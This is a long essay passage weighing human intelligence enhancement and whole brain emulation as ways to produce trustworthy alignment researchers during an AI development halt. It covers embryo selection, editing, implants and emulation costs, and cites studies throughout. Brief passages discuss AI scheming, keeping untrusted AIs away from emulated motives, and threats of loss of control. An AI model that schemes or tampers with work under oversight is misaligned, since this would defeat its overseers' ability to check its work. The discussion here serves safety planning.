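Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit on the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points, based on studies suggesting that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence. The geneticist Sasha Gusev put the limit at 6 points in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He used a study of siblings in which the best possible genetic score would explain only 14% of the variance, and reported that an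 existing score explained 4.9%. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

The figure is lower among siblings because they grow up in the same family. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* that some early scores picked up variants that were common in well-off groups, whose children did better for social reasons. These variants help predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but they don't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents.

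*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. A more recent company preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, claims a score that explains 16.4% of the variance on one test of reasoning, which would be worth nearly 7 points by the formula above. The preprint tests the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings, which is the right kind of test. But the score is used in a commercial product, so independent researchers need to check the figure. If they confirm it between siblings, Gusev's ceiling was too low.

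None of these estimates comes from measuring children who were selected as embryos. The review *Foretelling the Future* describes the practice as experimental, with most of the data coming from models. Karavani and colleagues did compare predicted and actual height in 28 real families. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the best score was the tallest in only 7 of those families and was shorter than average in 5.

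An average gain of 5 IQ points could matter if many parents used embryo selection, because a small shift in a bell curve greatly increases the number of people at the far end. About 10 in 100,000 selected children would have an IQ above 160, compared with about 3 in 100,000 ordinary children. But a gain of this size will not produce people smarter than von Neumann. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects building up over generations.

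### Breeding in the laboratory and editing embryos

Iterated selection would fit those generations into months. A laboratory would choose the cells with the best scores, turn them into eggs and sperm or their equivalent, combine them, and choose again from the results. Nobody would have to grow up between rounds, because only the final cell would become a child.

The fullest survey of such methods is *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who worked on alignment before turning to enhancement. He estimates that, once the biology works, repeated selection could raise a score by more than 10 standard deviations within a few months, for very roughly $100,000. Existing scores explain about 12% of the variance in IQ, which he rounds down to one-ninth. A 10-standard-deviation rise in the score would then raise expected IQ by 10 × √(1/9),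 or 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50 points.

That result depends heavily on the score's accuracy. The gain would be 33 points with the 4.9% accuracy that Gusev reports, and 61 points with the company's 16.4%. Benson-Tilsen's target is many people who are 7 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is one person in a trillion. If a million children of average parents each gained 50 points and otherwise varied as people normally do, about 50 of them would reach that level, but with a gain of 33 points each, probably none would.

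All these figures also assume that a score stays predictive far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* offers some support for this, because it found that prediction stayed linear across the distribution. People 3 standard deviations above average on the score were about one to two standard deviations above average in adult cognitive and educational outcomes. But a score 10 standard deviations above average would be far higher than anyone has ever had.

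Gusev gives another reason for caution. In several family studies, the variants that seem to raise a trait in the children who carry them seem to lower it when present in the parents. He doubts that the genes really work in opposite directions and thinks it more likely that the studies contain distortions researchers don't yet understand. Such distortions would do little harm when parents pick one embryo out of ten, but selection strong enough to add 50 points would exaggerate them along with everything else in the score.

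Editing is the other way to get past the limits of a single batch of embryos. The CRISPR gene-editing tool cuts DNA at a chosen place, so a laboratory could change an embryo's variants directly. A respondent in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* thought that a few hundred edits to one cell would produce someone smarter than any human who has ever lived, if researchers knew enough of the variants that cause differences in intelligence. That condition is hard to meet. A score can work well with variants that only sit near the causal ones, because parents usually pass both on together, but editing those nearby variants would achieve nothing.

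Few people are known to have been born from edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. He had tried to disable one gene to make the twins resistant to HIV, whereas enhancing intelligence would take hundreds of accurate edits.

According to Benson-Tilsen, the main bottleneck for all the strong genetic methods is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they form in the body. A cell kept in a dish for months may have the wrong marks, and then it won't develop into a healthy baby even if its genes are right.

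Researchers have overcome this in mice. In 2016 a Japanese team that included Katsuhiko Hayashi grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory and produced fertile offspring from them, although only a few per cent of the embryos became pups. Fertility clinics could not accept losing so many embryos, and human eggs take much longer to develop.

### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The most direct is to edit the same genetic variants into adults' brain cells. Unlike an embryo, a brain has billions of cells to reach, and the blood-brain barrier stops most of the vehicles that could carry a gene editor from passing from the blood into the brain. The editors also sometimes damage DNA.

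Doctors already use gene editing to treat disease. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease by correcting a mutation in his liver. Both treatments target one gene in a tissue that is fairly easy to reach.

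Even if gene edits could be delivered safely to the brain, age would limit their effect. Many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing, and by adulthood the brain has pruned many of its connections and lost much of its flexibility. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult editing is therefore a gain of about 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons or send signals to them. Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The device had 1,024 electrodes and let a paralysed man move a computer cursor by thinking, though many of its electrode threads later slipped out of place. This restores an ability that most people have, but it doesn't improve reasoning. Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to write a program that would do useful steps of a person's thinking.

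He sees more promise in using electrodes to link distant areas of one brain or the brains of two people. Neurons might learn to use the new connections by themselves. He guesses that linking areas within one brain would take more than a million connections to have a major effect, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding more would do serious damage. Linking two people might take far fewer connections, but he is unsure whether it would make either of them better at hard conceptual problems.

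Surgeons could also implant new neurons. Researchers have tried this on a small scale to treat brain damage, and clusters of human brain cells have connected to the brains of mice. Enhancing intelligence might take more than 100 million neurons, and nobody yet understands how to arrange them. Benson-Tilsen thinks existing drugs, brain training and better sleep are far too weak to raise intelligence as much as he has in mind.

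Adult methods also lack good data. Geneticists can learn which variants go with high intelligence by studying people already alive, but no similar data exist for adults who receive brain implants or new neurons. Gathering such data would be serial research in Soares's sense. In an *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen explains that each experiment might take months or years to prepare, and that the volunteer might then need years to develop new ways of thinking before any gain became clear. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy.

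### A halt measured in generations

If a halt begins in 2027 and parents conceive the first selected children that year, those children would become researchers between about 2047 and 2052. This assumes that growing up and training take 20 to 25 years, an estimate from a commenter on *New cause area*, an appeal for work on enhancement. These children would also come from the weakest genetic method. If iterated selection took another ten years to develop, the first researchers it produced would start work around 2060, and Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have years or decades after that.

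| Method | Main unsolved problem | Delay once it works | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting one of ten embryos | More accurate scores | 20–25 years | About 3–7 IQ points |
| Iterated selection or embryo editing | Getting healthy embryos from altered cells | 20–25 years | About 50 points, by Benson-Tilsen's estimate |
| Editing adult brains | Reaching billions of cells safely | Months or years | 30–45 points at most |
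| Linking brain tissue with electrodes | Over 100 times as many connections, without killing neurons | Months or years | Unknown |

Only the adult methods could be ready within a delay of about ten years, but they are the ones with no clear path to success. Benson-Tilsen thinks they would probably take decades too, unless somebody funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would consider joining such a project.

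Others have guessed at shorter and longer times. In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), Jed McCaleb estimated that adults could upgrade their minds in about 15 years, with very large error bars, and that people would lose control of AI in about six. On those numbers, slowing AI development would have to delay the loss of control by about nine years. One commenter, who had left a neuroscience PhD partly because academic obstacles made enhancement research so slow, put substantial enhancement 50 to 75 years away. Another saw essentially no chance of success within 15 years, arguing that nobody had a method that reliably worked even on chimpanzees and that testing alone could take that long.

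A programme that takes two generations needs a far more stable halt than a five-year programme does, because the halt has more time to collapse. If the halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 13% chance of lasting 40. At 1% a year, its chance of lasting 40 years is 67%.

Benson-Tilsen uses similar arithmetic to argue for starting early. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people could end the danger after 50 years. If they could end it after 40 years instead, their chance of doing so before dangerous AI arrives would rise from 8% to 13%. He considers this gain very valuable, and it is large for a field with so few people in it. Even then, enhancement would have an 87% chance of coming too late.

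Researchers would spend the early years of a halt on stem-cell biology, better polygenic scores and safer electrodes. They could do most of this work now, without waiting for a treaty. Medicine is also a reason to fund some of it, since choosing embryos for a lower risk of disease uses nearly the same techniques as choosing them for intelligence.

### Whether higher IQ would be enough

Genetic methods can only select for what researchers measure, and for intelligence that mostly means IQ. Yudkowsky and Soares want something more specific, the ability to tell a true solution from a seductive false one. Benson-Tilsen concedes that IQ leaves out much of what goes into solving hard problems. He thinks qualities such as wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are probably even harder to enhance.

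His answer is to enhance people in large numbers and hope that some of them also have the other qualities by chance. In the earlier example, 50 children in a million reached his target for IQ. If one in ten of them also had the necessary judgement, there would be five. Five might be enough if a few exceptional people could solve the problem, but the plan depends on mass use of a technology that doesn't yet exist.

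Benson-Tilsen also argues that judgement is a difficult cognitive skill, so intelligence should help with it. This is plausible for many kinds of judgement, but doubtful when people judge their own ideas, because intelligence also makes it easier to find arguments for a mistake.

### Enhanced people who work on AI

Some enhanced people might choose to build more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen has written separately about both sides of this concern. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification (HIA), begins with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence probably helps.

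The test assumes that intelligence rises or falls across society as a whole, but the danger depends on which work speeds up most. His better argument is that someone who doesn't care about the consequences can build AI by trial and error, while safe superintelligence may have to work the first time. Building it safely therefore depends more on theory and foresight, where very able people have the greatest advantage.

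*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) presents the opposing case that basic research on AI capability also depends on difficult ideas, so enhancement would speed it up too. Such research may attract very clever people because it is technical, ambitious and possible to do alone, and companies would pay them well. Regulation would gain less, because officials mostly need time to understand the danger and negotiate with one another, and better ideas do little to shorten that. Capability research could therefore advance faster than regulators can restrain it.

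Benson-Tilsen suggests that people smart enough to understand the danger would refuse to create it. But he notes that more people have recently been drawn to large-scale AI development despite many public warnings, which counts against his suggestion.

A halt removes part of this problem. Inspectors can find the large data centres that companies use to train frontier models, so enhanced engineers could not simply join a race. Theoretical work is much harder to stop, because people need only ordinary computers and conversation to do it. If enhanced theorists discovered how to train dangerous systems with far less computing power, a limit on chips that had held for decades might suddenly stop working. Enhancement would therefore make the halt harder to maintain just as the first enhanced researchers became productive.

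Commenters on *We have to Upgrade* also objected that biological minds can't keep pace with AI. One thought enhanced people could keep up for only a few weeks or months once AI systems were improving one another, but that enhancement could still help people make better early decisions, such as how to align the first powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the objection, which is why they want the halt first.

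Enhanced people might also use the time for work other than alignment. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they could design a stronger ban or a better form of enhancement, or cure the diseases that make people want superintelligence soon. Any of these could help extend the halt.

### Consent and unequal access

Unlike an adult who volunteers for an experimental brain implant, an embryo can't consent. Parents already make many decisions for their future children, but seldom to serve a national research programme. Benson-Tilsen replies that the same genetic techniques could make children exceptionally healthy. That would benefit the children, but the first families to try selection this strong would do so without knowing whether it was safe.

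The children might also grow up with no interest in alignment. A government could not force them to do creative research, and it would be wrong to try. Ishii warns that even ordinary embryo selection risks false expectations, stigma and treating children as objects, and thinks policymakers should consider prohibiting it. Those risks would be much worse if parents and officials expected a child to help save the world.

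Access would be unequal from the start. Polygenic scores work best for people whose ancestry resembles the original study participants', as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, so some families would gain less however much they paid. IVF is also expensive. Benson-Tilsen argues that society has a strong claim to equal access once the costly early stages are over, and he doubts that anyone could fairly restrict enhancement to people of good character. Wide access would be fairer and produce more potential researchers, but some of them would go into AI development.

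Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who object to enhancement can still support a halt and argue about the rest once the immediate danger has passed. That may make a halt easier to win. But since enhanced children would need more than 20 years to grow up, every year governments spent arguing would delay the first enhanced researchers by a year.

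## Whole brain emulation: what brain mapping and simulation have shown

Emulation would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, because it starts from an adult. If it worked, an emulation of an experienced alignment researcher would have that person's knowledge and skills from the first day. Besides speed and easy copying, a key part of the appeal for Carlsmith is that a faithful enough emulation would inherit human motives, whereas developers have to train motives into an AI. MIRI's 2024 strategy update also gives uploading, an informal word for emulation, as an example of cognitive enhancement.

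Inherited motives may not be enough to make an emulation a safe overseer, but that question only becomes practical if somebody can build one.

### Scan, translate, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology after a workshop in Oxford. They divide the work into three steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. This destroys the brain.
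2. **Translate.** Software traces every neuron through the images and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. It also identifies the types of cell and estimates how each one behaves. The result is a database of the brain's parts, with rules for how they change from moment to moment.
3. **Simulate.** A computer applies those rules over and over. A simulated body and environment give the brain something to sense and control.

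Whole brain emulation would not require a theory of intelligence. An emulator for an old games console reproduces what the console's processor and memory do at each step, so it can run the console's games even if its programmer doesn't know how they were written. Similarly, an emulated brain should think if its parts behave correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers would still need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect.

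An emulation reproduces the brain's parts, while a simulation may match only the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. This matters for alignment because an emulated overseer would face situations unlike any in the original person's life, where an imitation of past behaviour would be a poor guide.

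### How much detail an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail, the brain's finer workings don't affect what happens at larger scales. Computers have this property, since a program's results don't depend on the exact electric current in each component. Turbulent water lacks it because tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If brains lack it too, emulation may be infeasible.

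The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The workshop's consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, and scans fine enough to show features 5 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The table shows what emulating a human brain would require at some of these levels. The last column gives two estimates of the year when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough processing power to run an emulation at human speed, the first based on the price trend for ordinary computers and the second on the trend for supercomputers.

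| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections and the firing of each neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 or 2019 |
| 5 | Also electric currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 or 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2087 or 2044 |
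| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2093 or 2048 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 or 2111 |

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if it is enough to model the electrophysiology of neurons (level 5 in the paper). Even on the slower trend in computing power, a project with $1 billion to spend on hardware could afford it in 2049.

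The faster trend has already proved too optimistic. On that trend, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2019, but an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, performs about 67 trillion a second of the kind that brain models need. Reaching 10¹⁸ would take about 15,000 of these chips, costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, gives a more recent estimate, with many of the calculations done using the AI model Claude. It starts from a model that divides each neuron into five compartments. One human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mostly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. Running it on 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour.

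Speed would be limited too. The computer has to update every neuron once for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one update before they start the next. At five times human speed, they would have 20 millionths of a second for each update. The calculations would take 11 millionths, leaving 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 millionths of a second, which is too short for the calculations alone. Even five times human speed is far beyond anything achieved so far. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

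Thinking five times as fast would still help with research that has to happen in sequence. Six years of sequential thinking would take about 14 months if experiments didn't hold it up. But this is much less than the hundredfold speedup Kokotajlo imagines for AIs. There would also be few copies at first. On the memo's figures, 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. A halt might free many more chips, but inspectors would then have to check that a huge data centre was running emulated people and not training an AI.

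### Maps of small brains

Researchers have made complete wiring maps, or connectomes, for only a few small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress on the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | Whole brain complete since 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain |
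| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain |

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Nobody has completed one yet, even for the roundworm, whose wiring biologists had already spent 15 years tracing by hand. A consumer computer is powerful enough to simulate a worm, so hardware isn't holding researchers back.

Researchers trying to simulate the worm C. elegans mainly lack data on how its neurons behave. The best recordings capture about half its neurons at once. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to estimate many of the neurons' electrical properties from other species. Its simulated worm can move in a basic way, but it doesn't reproduce the real animal's learning or its navigation by smell and temperature.

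BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles, which wriggles towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. But its makers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model shows that a network with roughly the right wiring can be tuned to behave like a worm in one respect, but not that a scan is enough to recover the behaviour. It also can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

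Another team trained artificial neural networks to predict worms' brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without modeling the biology. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation by the diary standard, but the result shows how much data it takes to imitate even a tiny brain from recordings of its activity.

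The fruit fly provides the best evidence so far that a brain's wiring reveals its function. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole adult brain from its connectome. Each neuron in the model is a simple unit that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and the effect of each connection depends on the number of synapses and their likely chemical signal. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. It also reproduced a circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

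These results are impressive for such a simple model, but feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. The model doesn't learn, and it leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. According to the 2026 LessWrong memo, emulating a whole fly is still out of reach. A convincing video of a virtual fly walking would not prove that a fly had been emulated, since ordinary control software can also make a virtual body walk.

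### The cost of mapping a mouse or a person

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what the neurons did with how they connect. Very few other mammalian datasets allow this. But software identified the synapses, and people have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

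Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Experts mapping a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

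These costs are falling quickly, largely because of AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. They report that the latest software makes some important tracing errors at most a tenth as often as earlier methods did. Correcting the tracing of a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain may now cost about as much as imaging the tissue. If that held for a whole mouse brain, mapping it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions.

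Imaging a human brain would then become the main expense. The LessWrong memo estimates that electron microscopy would take about 190,000 microscope-years and perhaps $100 billion. Expansion microscopy instead uses a gel to swell brain tissue to many times its original size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It could reduce the total to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but only if someone combined the sharpness of today's best method with the speed of another, which nobody has done at scale.

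The raw images would also fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) before compression. Storing that much data would be demanding, but engineers know how to build more storage. Getting everything an emulation needs from the images is still an unsolved problem.

### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. It can't directly show which receptors a synapse contains, and those receptors help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to cells some distance away.

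In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters in worms. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring would predict, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm makes more than 300 kinds. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes any of them.

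Expansion microscopy could reveal some of the missing chemical detail, because researchers can stain particular proteins in the swollen tissue. But they would need to know which proteins to stain before scanning a person's brain, because the process would destroy the brain and they couldn't scan it again.

In small animals, researchers can partly fill the gaps by recording the living brain before they map it. That probably won't work for people. Recordings from mice cover about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, then using those rules to interpret scans of larger brains, though nobody has shown that rules learned from a fly apply to a person.

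Learning may be the hardest part to recover. A scan captures a brain at one moment, but a living brain keeps changing its synapses. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. They can't observe these changes in enough detail because the highest-resolution imaging methods destroy the tissue.

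Most existing models avoid the problem by keeping the synapses fixed. An emulated researcher built that way might follow a conversation for a minute but could not form lasting memories, so it could not do months of alignment research. Giving the emulation slightly wrong learning rules could be worse. The LessWrong memo compares the likely effect to long-term drug use, which can leave someone recognisable but with a different temperament and worse judgement.

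To find the right rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in many different ways and then destroy each one to see how it had changed. By the memo's estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. No one knows how many measurements would be needed. But the rules probably vary less between people than the wiring does, so much of this work might have to be done only once.

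### Testing whether an emulation is faithful

Even a perfect emulation would not match its original from moment to moment. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences soon grow into different behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation behave within the range expected of the original. A fair test must therefore measure how much the original's behaviour varies from one occasion to the next, and check whether the emulation differs from the original by more than that.

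Animals allow several kinds of test:

- Researchers can hold back some recordings of brain activity while they build the emulation, then see whether it predicts them.
- They can silence the same neuron in the emulation and in a living animal of the same kind, and compare the effects. This helps show whether the model works for the right reasons.
- They can put the emulation in a simulated body and give it problems that the model's builders never used.
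- They can train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

Flies would also allow a test of whether an emulation had captured an individual animal, because even genetically identical flies have lasting preferences for turning left or right. A generic model of the species would not reproduce a particular fly's preference, even if it walked well. If a fly turned left 70% of the time before the scan and its emulation did so in about 70 of 100 trials, the emulation would probably have captured something about that fly, since a fly with no preference would seldom turn left more than 60 times.

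Friends could ask a human emulation about shared experiences that nobody had written down. Good answers would be strong evidence that the emulation had kept the person's memories, but weaker evidence about how it would change, because errors in the learning rules might take months to appear. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, researchers could observe a year of its life in about ten weeks, but they would have no original left to compare it with. At best, they could judge whether it had changed more than people usually do.

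### Emulation with and without powerful AI

Without much help from AI, a human emulation is probably decades away. Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast of "before mid-century" was based mainly on trends in computer hardware, and holds only if scanning and biology keep up. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Sandberg's median estimate for the technology is 2064. If a halt on AI began in 2027 and had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 15% chance of lasting until 2064.

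Lack of effort explains some of the slow progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a government that took the idea seriously could probably speed up the work. But nobody has yet emulated a worm, so nobody can say how long it will take to emulate a mouse, which would have to come before emulating a person.

AI labour could greatly speed up the development of emulation. Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that it would take three to five years once fairly powerful AIs are available. The estimate assumes an enormous amount of AI labour, perhaps trillions of dollars, and governments using emergency powers to speed up construction. The roadmap describes emulation as very hard for a developer with a lead of one to three years and almost hopeless for one with a lead of only months.

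The LessWrong memo describes an even faster programme, which relies on superintelligent AI. The AI would remove most of the intellectual bottlenecks, but neurons in dishes would still take one to three months to mature, the chemical preparation of a brain would take weeks, and researchers would have to test the method on mice before risking a person. The programme would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. This estimate is useful as a lower limit, but a programme that needs superintelligence is little help to people who want emulations so that someone trustworthy can oversee the path to it.

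The fast version can't replace staged scaling, because it needs AIs that can transform neuroscience and that people can safely put to work. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest first using closely controlled AIs to learn how to prevent scheming, then using AIs that don't scheme to develop emulation. This order makes sense if preventing scheming is much easier than making AIs trustworthy enough for a handoff. The emulations could then make the judgements that people are unwilling to leave to AIs but would make too slowly themselves.

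AIs that people don't fully trust could also do parts of the work, because inspectors can compare a traced neuron with the original images and test predictions about a fly on living flies. A subtle change to an emulated person's motives would be harder to notice, so an AI with aims of its own would have to be kept away from that part or checked very carefully.

Plan A's long stop might be just long enough to produce the first emulations. If expert-level AIs could do the work in three to five years, emulations would appear near the end of the five years the plan allows. But they would come too late to guide most of the alignment research, and the project would compete with that research for AI labour. Under Plan A, emulation looks more useful as a fallback in case the AIs never become trustworthy enough for a handoff.

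Preparing now may not bring that exit much closer. In the LessWrong memo, T is the number of months that emulation takes once powerful AI exists, Δ is the number of months that earlier work saves, and h is the monthly chance that a moratorium on further AI development collapses. The chance that the earlier work makes the difference between success and failure is approximately

h × Δ × exp(−h × T)

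Saving time on emulation matters little if the moratorium is very stable, because it would last long enough anyway, or very fragile, because it would still collapse too soon. The time saved matters most when h, the moratorium's rate of collapse, equals 1/T, where T is the time emulation takes. The author assumes that emulation takes 12 months and that spending $100 million today would save only 0.3 months, because powerful AIs would redo most of the work. Even at the most favourable h, the money raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

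That result depends mostly on the 0.3-month figure. In a halt without powerful AI, nobody would redo the work so quickly, and an extra $100 million could be worth far more to such a small field. Early experiments on worms and flies could also settle whether emulation is feasible, which governments would want to know before spending trillions on it.

### Brain-inspired AI and a second transition

Research on emulation might produce a new kind of AI before it produced an emulation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that scientists could learn enough about the brain to copy some of its methods before they could reproduce a whole person. The resulting AI would have the brain's abilities without human motives, and he thought it might be especially unsafe. The 2008 roadmap had listed better AI among the possible uses of partial results.

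AI has since advanced quickly with little help from detailed brain maps, so this danger looks smaller than it did in 2014. The LessWrong memo roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this estimate, so it deserves little weight by itself, but it is plausible while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI directly.

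During a long halt, the danger would grow again. The brain learns from far less data than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. To build an emulation that can learn, researchers would have to discover how the brain does it. If they published those learning rules, someone might use them to train a dangerous AI with too few chips for inspectors to detect. Emulation research would therefore need its own restrictions, especially on the study of learning, even though that is the area that most needs more scientists.

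A failed emulation could be dangerous in a similar way. Carlsmith counts an emulation that doesn't keep human motives as AI. It would be an unfamiliar kind of AI, and it might still sound like a person its makers trusted.

Bostrom's other concern was that even if whole brain emulation succeeded, people would still have to deal with superintelligent AI. They would first have to survive the arrival of emulations, which could disrupt economies and shift power, and then the arrival of superintelligence. Going through both transitions may be more dangerous than going through one, unless the first makes the second much safer.

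Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to superintelligence carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. If emulated researchers then cut the risk from superintelligence to 30%, the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, which is lower than the risk of going straight to superintelligence. If they only cut it to 45%, the total is 50.5%, which is slightly higher. With these numbers, developing emulations first lowers the total risk only if it brings the risk from superintelligence below about 44%.

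Bostrom recognised that emulations might make the later transition to advanced AI safer, since emulated researchers would have more time and ability to work on AI safety before it happened. But he was mainly considering a world in which emulations came before advanced AI. If powerful AIs have to build the emulations, people will have faced much of the danger from AI before the first emulated researcher starts work.

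## Whether enhanced or emulated humans could be trusted with the task

Enhancement and emulation are slow and uncertain, but their supporters think they are worth pursuing, partly because people already have goals that others can mostly accept. If people keep those goals after being enhanced or emulated, either route would avoid the hardest part of alignment.

### Researchers who come "pre-aligned"

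In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would also have essentially the same emotions and brain structure as ordinary people. An AI can sound like a person but have very different drives, which people would find much harder to understand.

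Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers given this task should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. The enhancement should also be modest. The researchers would only need enough ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while becoming superintelligences themselves.

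Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some risk would remain. Anyone who relies on other people's work faces a principal-agent problem, meaning those people may pursue their own interests where nobody can see. This matters much more when the work is building superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. But they expect this problem to be far easier to solve than controlling an AI whose makers don't understand it.

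These conditions are hard to meet while also making people capable enough for the task. Yudkowsky and Soares want people a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann, but their reason for trusting such people is that they would differ only modestly from everyone else. A child selected as an embryo cannot be enhanced slowly, because selection provides all the extra ability at once. An emulation project could also go from one copy to a thousand in an afternoon.

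### Good motives and the incentive to take over

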